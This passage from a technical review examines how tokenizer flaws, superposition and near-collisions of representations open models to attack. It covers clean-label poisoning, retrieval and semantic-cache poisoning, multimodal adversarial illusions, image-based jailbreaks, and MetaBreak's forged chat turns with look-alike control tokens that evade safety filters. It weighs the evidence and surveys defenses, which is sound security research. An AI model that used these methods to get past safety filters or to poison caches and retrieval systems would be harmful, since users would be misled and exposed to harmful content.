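The most direct way to prevent under-trained tokens is to build the vocabulary from the same text that trains the model, as GPT-NeoX's developers did. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) applies a related principle to multilingual tokenizers by adjusting the mix of scripts in the tokenizer's training text to match each script's intended share of the vocabulary. Its tokenizer needed fewer tokens per word than one assembled from separately trained vocabularies. Rana and colleagues measured efficiency rather than glitch tokens, so their results do not show whether the approach prevents failures.

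Developers can also remove the fragments that BPE leaves behind. Rana and colleagues describe two variants of BPE that do this while building the vocabulary. PickyBPE discards merges that add little, and Scaffold-BPE removes tokens that serve mainly as steps toward longer ones. A third method, LiteToken, removes tokens that are common during merging but rare in the final tokenized text. According to Miyashita, such tokens make up about 10% of major vocabularies.

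Choosing a smaller vocabulary does not reliably reduce the number of glitch tokens. ChatGLM2-6B's vocabulary is half the size of its predecessor's, but Li and colleagues' results imply that the number of glitch tokens rose from about 1,200 to 5,300. Among the ten models in the GlitchPatch study, Mistral-7B had the smallest vocabulary and the highest share of glitch tokens.

Checking the vocabulary before release can catch other tokenizer errors too. Land and Bartolo found that Google's Gemma had dedicated tokens for HTML tags, but its tokenizer never used those tokens because it split the tags into pieces first. The Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

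## Does packing many features into few dimensions create openings for attack?

A model can confuse inputs even when all their tokens are well trained, because it has more features to represent than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the model usually represents as a direction in its vector space. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap. One feature can then produce a false signal when the model reads another, which is called interference. Experiments on toy models show that interference can create openings for attack. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker, and there is no known case of researchers tracing a jailbreak to interference.

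Some overlap is unavoidable in a language model. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, whose output layer has more than 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of them can be at right angles to one another.

### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

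Suppose each of the five directions is an arrow of length 1. Neighboring arrows are 72° apart, so their inner product is 0.309. Non-neighboring arrows are 144° apart, so their inner product is −0.809. The network's state is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by its feature's value. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of this state with the feature's arrow.

If only feature A is present, with a value of 1, the readout is 1 for A, 0.309 for each of its neighbors and −0.809 for the other two features. The network can filter out the false signals by adding a negative number, the bias, to each readout and then replacing negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.

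This filter fails when A is absent but both its neighbors are present. Their arrows point equally far to either side of A's, so the sideways parts cancel and the sum points in A's direction. If both neighbors have a value of 1.618, the sum has a length of 2 × 0.309 × 1.618 = 1. This is the same point as A alone with a value of 1, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Feature values in the experiment never exceeded 1, but the same problem occurs at smaller values. For example, both neighbors at 0.809 give the same point as A at 0.5.

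The ambiguity adds little to the network's training loss because the features rarely occur together. If each feature independently appears in 10% of inputs, A occurs alone in about 6.6% of all inputs, while its two neighbors occur together, without any other feature, in only about 0.7%.

These collisions are consistent with the theorem that different prompts almost never produce the same state. Feature values vary continuously, so infinitely many combinations of five values lead to the same point in two dimensions. But prompts of limited length form a finite set, and each one produces a single combination of values. For an exact collision, a prompt would have to produce a value like 1.618034… exactly. A near-collision requires much less precision. If a prompt gave both neighbors a value of 1.6, its state would be only about 0.011 away from the state for A.

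### What an attacker gains

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the readout of A and can change the five feature values by a total length of 1, meaning that the squares of the changes add up to 1. Leaving aside the bias and the ReLU, the attacker could raise the readout by at most 1 if the features did not overlap, since only a change to A would affect it. In the pentagon, all five features affect it. The best attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with A:

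| Feature | Overlap with A | Change in value | Effect on A's readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.632 | +0.632 |
| Each of the two neighbors | 0.309 | +0.195 | +0.060 |
| Each of the other two | −0.809 | −0.512 | +0.414 |

The total effect is

√(1² + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = √2.5 ≈ 1.58

An attacker can raise A's readout by √1.5, or about 1.22, without changing A. If the features did not overlap, the attacker could not raise it that much even by using the whole budget on A.

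Most of the gain comes from lowering the two features on the far side of the pentagon. If those features are absent and their values cannot go below zero, the attacker can use only A and its neighbors, and the maximum falls to 1.09. The gain therefore depends on which features the input already contains.

The 2.5 under the root is the number of features per dimension. The same rule applies to larger sets of arrows of length 1 if they are spread evenly. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the maximum effect would be √5, or about 2.24.

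### Testing the effect in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested this by making features rarer, which leads a network to store more of them in the same space. They attacked each network with changes of up to 10% of the average length of an input. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks, because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

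Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a more standard attack that follows the gradient of the network's error. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and again found that vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. In that arrangement, each feature overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes the false signal.

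Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by including attacked inputs in the training data, a method called adversarial training. This reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about twice as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

#### Removing the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could check whether an attack had really fooled the network. Each input contains several numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. After an attack, they recomputed the correct class and counted the attack as a success only if the network's answer had changed while the correct class had stayed the same.

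The network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then calculates a score for each class. To move an input from class *j* to class *k*, the best attack changes each input number by an amount proportional to

(readout vector of *k* − readout vector of *j*) · direction of the input number

Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. This match is weak evidence for interference, because in a linear network like this one the gradient points in much the same direction whether or not the features overlap.

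Removing the overlap was a stronger test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to keep the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. In a related test, the researchers varied the number of classes and measured the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
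|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Having more classes also gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, but this cannot explain the whole pattern, because the network was correct 87.2% of the time with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% of the time with eight classes in two dimensions.

#### Why attacks transfer

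An attack built on one network should work on another if their features overlap in the same way. One network's features can be arranged as a rotated copy of the other's, since rotation does not change the inner products, which measure the overlap. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data, because these correlations affect how a network arranges its features.

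When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When inputs from certain pairs of classes occurred together, the networks placed the two classes in each pair at right angles, and 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. If real models behave the same way, attacks built on an open model could exploit interference in a closed one trained on similar data.

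#### Which classes an attack uses

The arrangement of the classes also determines which parts of the input an attack changes. Suppose the arrow for class 1 points right, the arrow for class 2 points up, and an attack tries to move an input from class 1 to class 2. If the arrow for class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If the arrow for class 3 points down and to the right, the best attack strongly reduces that evidence.

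In one experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks that moved an input between two of the remaining classes left the isolated class's numbers unchanged. This shows that attacks concentrate on overlapping features, but it does not show that the isolated class is harder to attack.

### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, on four datasets of small photographs. They inserted a narrow layer before the output to make the class directions overlap. When an attack made a model classify a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers predicted such side effects from the overlaps between classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects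 was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

Like narrow layers, weight decay can cause overlap. This common training method keeps a model's parameters small, and it can lead a network to use only a few of its dimensions. As the researchers increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

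However, reducing the overlap in the last layer did not make the classifiers much harder to attack. With two dimensions, they classified 57.6% of ordinary images and 11.5% of attacked images correctly. With ten, they classified 89.1% and 13.8% correctly, so the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the uniformly low accuracy under attack as evidence that limited capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability. But it also means that the attacks did not need much overlap in the last layer. They may have exploited overlap in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

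The high transfer rates may not carry over either, because the researchers measured them only in toy models. Vision transformers trained from scratch did learn similar arrangements in each run, apparently because the same classes were hard to distinguish. But when the researchers started from a model already trained on millions of images, its accuracy was near 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs.

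#### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Researchers cannot directly set the amount of superposition in a realistic model, so Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild each internal state from a few directions chosen from a long list. These directions are estimates of the model's features. The autoencoders rebuilt the states of the adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

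They also found that attacked images activated more features, as expected if the attacks exploited interference. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A simpler, single-step attack raised it only to 128, so looking for a large increase would not reliably detect attacks.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread over its directions. Adversarial training increased this number on tasks with two classes, at most doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. The result for ResNet18 fits this pattern, because its task had 1,000 classes. Larger networks were more likely to gain features.

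Bereska and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. The findings do rule out a simple rule that fewer features always mean more robustness, but interference could still be a cause, because a network could store more features and still arrange them more safely. Gorton and Lewis found that some of their toy networks were more robust than the amount of superposition would suggest.

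### Interference or fragile patterns?

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an older theory, that attacks exploit real but fragile patterns in the data. A faint texture, for example, might help predict an image's label even though a tiny change to the image can erase it. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a model assigned them wrong labels, then trained a new model on these images and their wrong labels. The new model learned to classify ordinary images correctly. This suggests that the alterations contained real information about the classes and were not just noise that happened to fool one model.

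Gorton and Lewis suggest an explanation based on superposition, in which an attack activates interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a new model can learn from them. They did not test this explanation.

The two theories are compatible, since one concerns patterns in the data and the other concerns how a model stores them. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Their toy task also shows that fragile patterns cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. Every number in the input was real evidence for its class, yet attacks succeeded only when the network had to compress the classes.

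*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the theories in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty features are strong and 70 are weak, with the weak ones representing fragile patterns. Adversarial training caused the network to drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training sometimes kept all 100. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing fragile features, which leaves fewer features overall.

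The experiment's design made this outcome likely, because the weak features never had a value above 0.2, while the attacks had a length of roughly 1 and could easily overwhelm them. The experiment shows that the two theories can be compatible, but not how often features in real data are both fragile and overlapping.

### Language models

Researchers have done much less work on language models. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied interference in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. The paper describes this as a study of polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated features. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. When they pushed the model's state in the direction of one feature, its predictions shifted toward words associated with the other, and the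 shift was larger when the directions overlapped more.

A second method, which calculated the push from the gradients of particular words, had about ten times the effect. But the size of the effect hardly depended on the overlap, so interference may not be the explanation.

Both methods require access to the model's internal states. To test an attacker who can only submit text, Gong and colleagues chose short snippets that activated interfering features in the two small models, then placed them in front of a prompt to larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, words for locations were among the 30 most likely next tokens in 28.2% of cases with these snippets, compared with 24.5% with random snippets.

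The main results cover three larger models and three categories of words. The advantage over random snippets ranged from 0.3 to 6.0 percentage points. In two of the nine comparisons, snippets with low overlap worked better than those with high overlap, and the researchers found no clear effect for several other categories. They inferred the overlaps from the small models instead of measuring them in the larger ones.

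Some of the overlaps may reflect real associations. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini which of two pairs of features was more closely related, it chose the pair with the higher overlap 64.3% of the time, although the descriptions in both pairs were equally dissimilar. One overlapping pair linked Beethoven with frustration, which could reflect what people write about his deafness.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, adversarially trained GPT-2 Small using attacks that changed its token embeddings directly. The resulting model was much less sensitive to such attacks than a version given the same amount of ordinary training. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructed its internal states with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer features were active when the model had to choose the right name to complete a sentence. These results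 are consistent with less superposition, but the experiment manipulated robustness rather than superposition, so it does not show that interference caused the original vulnerability. Also, an attacker who can only submit text cannot make arbitrary changes to embeddings.

Neither study tested whether a model would comply with a harmful request. Some jailbreaks shift a prompt's internal representation, but interference is not the only possible cause of such a shift. To trace a jailbreak to interference, researchers would have to identify the features that trigger a refusal, then show that the jailbreak suppresses them by activating unrelated features with overlapping directions. They would also have to show that the model refuses again when they remove the overlap.

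## Can an attacker build an input that matches a chosen representation?

Yes, if the attacker has the network that computes the representation, or a close substitute. The near-collisions in earlier sections are side effects of a model's design and training. An attacker can also make one on purpose, by changing an input step by step until its vector is close to that of a chosen target. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, state the objective for images in one line:

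minimize ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f* is the network, *t* is the target image, *b* is the attacker's starting image and *x* is the altered version of *b*. The first term moves the vector of *x* closer to that of *t*. The second keeps *x* looking like *b*, and β sets the balance between the two terms. For text, attackers usually replace the second term with a requirement that the text carry a certain message or read fluently.

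The systems most exposed are those that act on similarity alone. They use an embedding model, or encoder, which turns a whole text or image into one vector. A search engine ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Retrieval-augmented generation adds the closest documents to a language model's prompt. A semantic cache reuses the stored answer to a similar earlier question, and a filter may block anything close to a forbidden concept. In each of these systems, a near-collision is enough to produce the wrong result, so it is much easier than in the earlier cases to show that an attack depends on one.

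### Poisoned training images

Shafahi and colleagues used the objective to plant a harmful example in a classifier's training data. They started with InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, and kept it fixed while they trained a new final layer to separate dogs from fish. To make the classifier mistake a particular fish for a dog, they altered a photograph of a dog until its vector nearly matched the fish's. The photograph still looked like a dog, so a human reviewer would label it correctly. The final layer then learned to classify that vector as a dog, and it gave the fish the same label because the fish's vector was so close.

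One poisoned image among 1,801 was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack succeeded every time partly because the final layer in this setup had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image.

A single poisoned image failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a smaller network. Training changed the early layers, which moved the poisoned frog's vector away from the target airplane's and back among those of the other frogs. The attack failed when the near-collision disappeared, which is good evidence that it depended on the near-collision. To restore the attack, the researchers used 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target. This worked about 60% of the time for one pair of classes, but those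 images contained part of the target.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) identifies differences between networks as the main obstacle when the attacker does not have the victim's model. *MetaPoison* (2020) avoids this problem. It does not rely on feature collisions and reached 100% success with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000, so successful poisoning does not prove that there was a near-collision. Collisions can also help defenders find poisoned images, since a poisoned "frog" has airplanes as its nearest neighbors. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) looks for training images whose labels disagree with their neighbors' labels.

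### Text that matches an unrelated query

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) built texts that models judged similar to a given, unrelated text. When searching for these texts, they excluded words related to the given text. In a document retrieval test, they inserted such texts into irrelevant articles ranked between 900th and 1,000th, and half of the articles moved into the top ten.

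Those texts were gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable they are under a language model. Fluent versions moved only 12% of the articles into the top ten but were harder to filter. On a set of conversations, a threshold strict enough to block 90% of the fluent texts would also have blocked 94% of the genuine ones.

Some of these results don't involve near-collisions of representations, because the models read both texts together and output a single score instead of comparing two vectors. One model for suggesting replies did compare separate vectors, using their inner product. It ranked the gibberish first among the candidate replies 99.8% of the time and the fluent text 86% of the time.

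An attacker wants one passage that matches the many different queries a search engine receives on a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, show that this reduces to matching a single vector, because a passage's average inner product with many query vectors equals its inner product with the average of those vectors. Their attack, GASLITE, averages the vectors of a sample of queries on the topic, then adds text to the attacker's message until the whole passage's vector aligns with that average.

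In one demonstration, a single added passage appeared in the top ten results for more than 65% of new queries about the chosen topic. Across nine encoders, attackers generally needed to add passages amounting to no more than 0.0001% of the collection to appear in the top results for most queries on a topic. When they targeted a single known query, their passage consistently ranked first. They could also reach queries on unrelated topics, but needed many more passages to do so.

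Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders differed greatly in how vulnerable they were. Those that compare vectors by inner product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. One likely reason is that an inner product depends on vector length. The vector (6, 8) gets twice the score of (3, 4) for every query, although both point the same way. A passage with a long vector can therefore rank first even if its direction isn't especially close to the query's. Encoders whose vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions also tended to be more vulnerable.

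### Stolen matches in semantic caches

A semantic cache exposes users more directly than a search engine does, because it returns a stored answer without running the language model again. By default, GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache, reuses an answer if the similarity between the new question and a stored one is at least 0.8. To poison the cache, an attacker submits a query that resembles a common question but makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. The cache stores that answer and later returns it to other users who ask the common question.

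Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, tested this on caching services from Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba without knowing which encoders the services used. The attack succeeded in 82%, 89% and 87% of cases. The effect is temporary because caches delete old entries. Alibaba's cache deleted them after ten seconds by default, so an attacker would have to keep submitting the query.

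Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) that the weakness is inherent in semantic caching. They compare the cache's vectors to hashes, the short codes that computers use to look up data. In a secure hash function, a tiny change to the input changes the code completely, which makes matching inputs hard to find. A semantic cache can't work this way because it has to match paraphrases.

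They also derive a lower limit on errors:

share of reuses that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of queries for which the answer is right) / (share of queries for which the cache reuses it)

If a stored answer is right for 1 query in 1,000 but the cache returns it for 2 in 1,000, at least half of those responses are wrong. This minimum error rate is above zero only when the cache returns an answer more often than the answer is right, so it shows that loose matching causes errors but does not prove that every cache makes them.

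CacheAttack adds an optimized ending to a malicious instruction so that the instruction's vector matches that of an unrelated question. The cache returned the planted entry for about 87% of the targeted questions. In a test on software agents, which use a model's output to choose and run tools, the attack cut answer accuracy from 87% to 3%. In another demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the agent reused a planted response that contained an order to sell 5,000 shares.

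#### Why a stricter threshold does not solve the problem

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, point out that two questions can be similar without having the same correct answer. If a question that needs a different answer is at least as similar to the stored question as a paraphrase is, any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the other question.

Near-collisions also happen without an attacker. The researchers replayed 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a strict matching threshold of 0.90. Of the matches, 84% were wrong according to the benchmark's grouping of equivalent prompts. An attacker could probably use some of these near-collisions and would only have to find them.

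To compare defenses, the researchers set each one to reject about 5% of legitimate matches. They tested three kinds of poisoned entry: CacheAttack's optimized endings, questions with a wrong answer attached, and fluent rewordings that steer the model toward a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of poisoned entries each defense blocked with an encoder called e5.

| Defense | Optimized ending | Attached answer | Fluent rewording | Added time per match |
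|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95.5 | 37.2 | 24.0 | None |
| Secret text added before encoding | 100 | 61.4 | 37.5 | None |
| LaCache | 100 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with answer check | 98.2 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 0.02 ms |

The last row is the researchers' own method. A poisoned query usually combines a rewrite of the common question with extra text that produces the wrong answer. Its first check, Deletion Gain, removes parts of the stored query and tests whether the rest becomes more similar to the user's question. Removing the attacker's extra text increases the similarity, while removing part of an ordinary paraphrase usually reduces it. Removing a harmless request for a short answer also increases the similarity, so a second check tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. The cache rejects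 the match only if both tests are positive.

The method also held up fairly well against attackers who knew about it. In the strongest such test, the attackers' success rate fell from 59% to 9%. The method assumes that the language model answers every plain rewording of the question correctly, so it does not protect against attackers who store a mistake that the model already makes.

*LaCache* (2026) checks the answer as well as the question by generating the first few tokens of a new answer and comparing them with the stored one. The idea is that an attacker has less control over the model's answer than over the query. The paper reports that this reduced successful attacks to nearly zero, and it gives a proof for answers that differ in meaning. The much lower figures in the table are consistent with the proof, because comparing answers is itself a similarity test, and two answers that differ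 only in a name or a number can be nearly identical in wording.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that secret text lowered the share of targeted questions for which the cache returned CacheAttack's planted entry by at most 21 percentage points. In the later test, shown in the table, secret text blocked every planted entry. But that test also recalibrated the threshold, and raising the threshold alone blocked 95.5% of them.

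Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of vectors, and it blocked 61.5% of the fluent attacks, compared with 24% for a higher similarity threshold. This suggests that cosine similarity does not capture much of the information in the vectors. A classifier that used the results of the deletion and answer checks blocked 96.7%, so the original text contained further useful information. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent all attacks on other users, but it would remove most of the savings from sharing answers.

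### Images and sounds that match unrelated text

Some encoders place images, sounds and text in a common vector space, so that a photograph of a dog is close to the word "dog" and the sound of barking. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) slightly altered images and sounds so that their vectors matched those of unrelated text. They call the results adversarial illusions.

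In ImageBind, an open encoder from Meta, an ordinary photograph and its correct label had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, so an attacker can easily produce a closer match. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255 raised the similarity between an image and a random wrong label to 0.96. A classifier that chose the closest label then made the intended mistake every time. A change of a single step was enough in 93% of cases.

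The same altered image can mislead any system that uses the encoder, including one built after the attacker made the image. When the researchers passed the altered images' vectors to an image generator, 64% of the resulting pictures showed the attacker's target. They also altered thermal images so that a classifier labeled every person as "street" and every street as "person". A filter that searches for dangerous content by similarity could likewise miss it or raise a false alarm.

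Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, used this kind of match to jailbreak language models that accept images. Such a model receives an image as vectors from a vision encoder, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The researchers altered a harmless-looking image until its vector matched that of harmful text or a harmful picture. They submitted it with a generic written prompt, so the harmful part of the request reached the language model through the image rather than the text. They needed access to the vision encoder but not to the language model.

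Accounts differ on how inconspicuous these images are. Zhang, Jha and colleagues, who cite the work under an earlier title, describe the alterations as very large and visible. The near-collision in the encoder is only the first step of this attack, because the language model still has to comply after receiving the matching vector.

Simple defenses work until the attacker plans for them. Saving an image as a JPEG removes fine detail, which reduced the success rate of illusions against ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When the researchers included JPEG compression in their optimization, the rate rose to 88%. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) instead use a generative model to produce several cleaned versions of the input and combine the results. This reduced the success rate against ImageBind to nearly zero.

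### Image pairs that CLIP encodes alike

CLIP also has near-collisions that nobody engineered. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They call these CLIP-blind pairs. For example, the two images in a pair might show a dog facing different ways.

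They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, and people answered 95.7% correctly. A model scored a point only if it answered both questions about a pair correctly, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that. The models date from 2023, so the scores do not describe current ones.

Tong and colleagues grouped the differences into nine kinds, such as direction, number and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models improved clearly on only two of them. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two language models that use CLIP as their vision encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is weak evidence that CLIP causes their failures, because it rests on nine data points and some questions may simply be harder. The researchers got better evidence by mixing DINOv2's vectors into LLaVA's input. LLaVA then answered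 more of the visual questions correctly, although too large a share of DINOv2's vectors made it worse at following instructions.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that two images with opposite labels may have enough else in common to justify similar vectors, so a system should look for the directions that matter to its task instead of trying to correct the overall distances. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no space like CLIP's can meet all the requirements of common tasks if cosine similarity is the only measure, and proposes a small network that compares individual words with individual parts of an image. Both proposals change how the encoder's output is used and leave the encoder itself unchanged.

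Tong and colleagues did not test an attack. But an attacker who found a useful pair would not need to alter either image, so a defense that removes alterations would have nothing to remove.

### Attacking an encoder the attacker cannot inspect

For most of these attacks, the attacker needs the encoder's parameters to calculate which changes will help. Attackers can often get them, because many search tools and caches use open encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that seven of the ten best-performing retrieval encoders at the time were open. If the encoder is closed, the attacker can build the input using an open one instead, and the table shows how often this worked.

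| Study | Similar encoder | Dissimilar encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, paraphrase detection | 65% | 0% |
| Zhang, Jha and colleagues, image labels | 88–100% | 0–1% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, semantic caches | 79–87% | 50–60% |

In the first two studies, an input built on one encoder almost never worked on a dissimilar one. Zhang, Jha and colleagues optimized each image on two encoders with different designs, which raised success to 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP, an encoder for sounds, images and text. The AudioCLIP figure comes from a partially trained version that was still close to CLIP, and the images did not transfer to the fully trained version.

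They also attacked Titan, a closed encoder from Amazon. Only 3% of their images worked without further changes. They raised this to 42% by querying Titan about 18,000 times per image and keeping the changes that brought the vector closer to the target. The queries cost about $1 per image.

Attacks on caches transfer better, perhaps because the inputs have more in common with their targets. Song and colleagues excluded related words, so their texts could match only through a peculiarity of one model. A poisoned query that contains a rewrite of the common question resembles that question, and any good encoder will give the two similar vectors, so an attacker has little need to know which encoder the cache uses. The high success rates on commercial caches also reflect retries, because CacheAttack tests its candidates on the real service and tries another if one fails. Response time helps it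 tell whether a candidate worked, since a stored answer arrives faster than a new one.

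## Which jailbreaks use look-alike tokens or the position of text?

One published jailbreak, *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), replaces control tokens that a chat system might block with ordinary tokens that have similar embeddings. Several other attacks depend on how long a prompt is or where text appears in it, but there is no direct evidence that position aliasing or a near-collision causes any of them.

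### Ordinary tokens that imitate control tokens

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Control tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the user or the model. A user who can enter these tokens can make the model treat part of the user's text as the start of its own answer. If the user writes a start that agrees to a harmful request, the model may continue it.

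MetaBreak has four parts. The first forges a turn in the conversation, and the second keeps the platform's own control tokens from disrupting the forgery. The third breaks up sensitive words so that a separate safety filter is less likely to recognize them. The fourth gets around platforms that strip control tokens from user input by replacing each one with an ordinary token whose embedding is close to its own.

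The replacement can work because the filter checks for particular tokens, while the model's layers receive only embeddings. If an ordinary token's embedding is close enough to a control token's, the layers may treat the two tokens alike.

Closeness here is measured by distance because cosine similarity gave poor replacements in some models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average embedding had a length of 0.816 for ordinary tokens but only 0.006 for control tokens. Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4 had similar gaps. Because cosine similarity ignores length, it can match a control token with an ordinary one whose embedding is more than a hundred times as long.

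Zhu and colleagues tested the attack with 440 requests on 44 topics, some as mild as drafting a lease. The table shows the percentage of requests that four open models fulfilled.

| Model | Plain request | MetaBreak with control tokens | With random ordinary tokens instead | With control tokens stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 31.6 | 87.3 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32.3 | 45.2 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
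| Gemma-2 | 10.2 | 45.5 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 | 37.7 | 69.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 |
| Average | 28.0 | 62.0 | 28.6 | 26.4 |

When the closest ordinary tokens replaced the control tokens, the attack succeeded about as often as with the real ones. The success rate fell as the replacements became less similar. In Phi-4, a drop in the similarity score from 83.1% to 77.1% cut the success rate by 33.9 percentage points. Random tokens did not work as replacements.

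It is less clear that the replacements work because the model treats them as control tokens. In Gemma-2 and Phi-4, the same token was the closest match for both the token that opens a turn and the token that closes one. A model that treated this replacement as an exact copy of one marker would misinterpret it when it replaced the other.

The replacements may also be under-trained. In three of the models, the control tokens have very short embeddings, so only ordinary tokens with very short embeddings can be close to them. Such short embeddings are a typical sign of poor training, and rescaling before the first layer can move them far apart. The attack might therefore work partly because the replacements are strange tokens, as may happen with glitch tokens in harmful prompts. Random tokens are a poor comparison for testing this, because most are well trained. Equally under-trained tokens whose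 embeddings point in other directions would be a better one. This doubt is weaker for Gemma-2, whose control tokens have embeddings of ordinary length.

MetaBreak also worked on seven commercial services, including the then-recent GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. On average, it succeeded with 59.8% of requests, compared with 22.3% for plain requests. But none of these attacks used look-alike tokens. The two chatbot platforms did not strip control tokens, and the programming interfaces for the closed models let a developer label messages as the user's or the model's. So look-alike tokens have worked only in the laboratory. Finding them also requires the model's embeddings, which are not public for closed models.

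The reviewers for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper and were convinced that control tokens drive the attack's success. They noted gaps in the ablations, the threat model and the reporting, and wrote that the paper barely explored how easily platforms could patch the weakness. Zhu and colleagues suggest training models to reject the attack's typical patterns or using filters to detect them, but expect attackers to change the patterns. They advise against relying on keeping control tokens secret.

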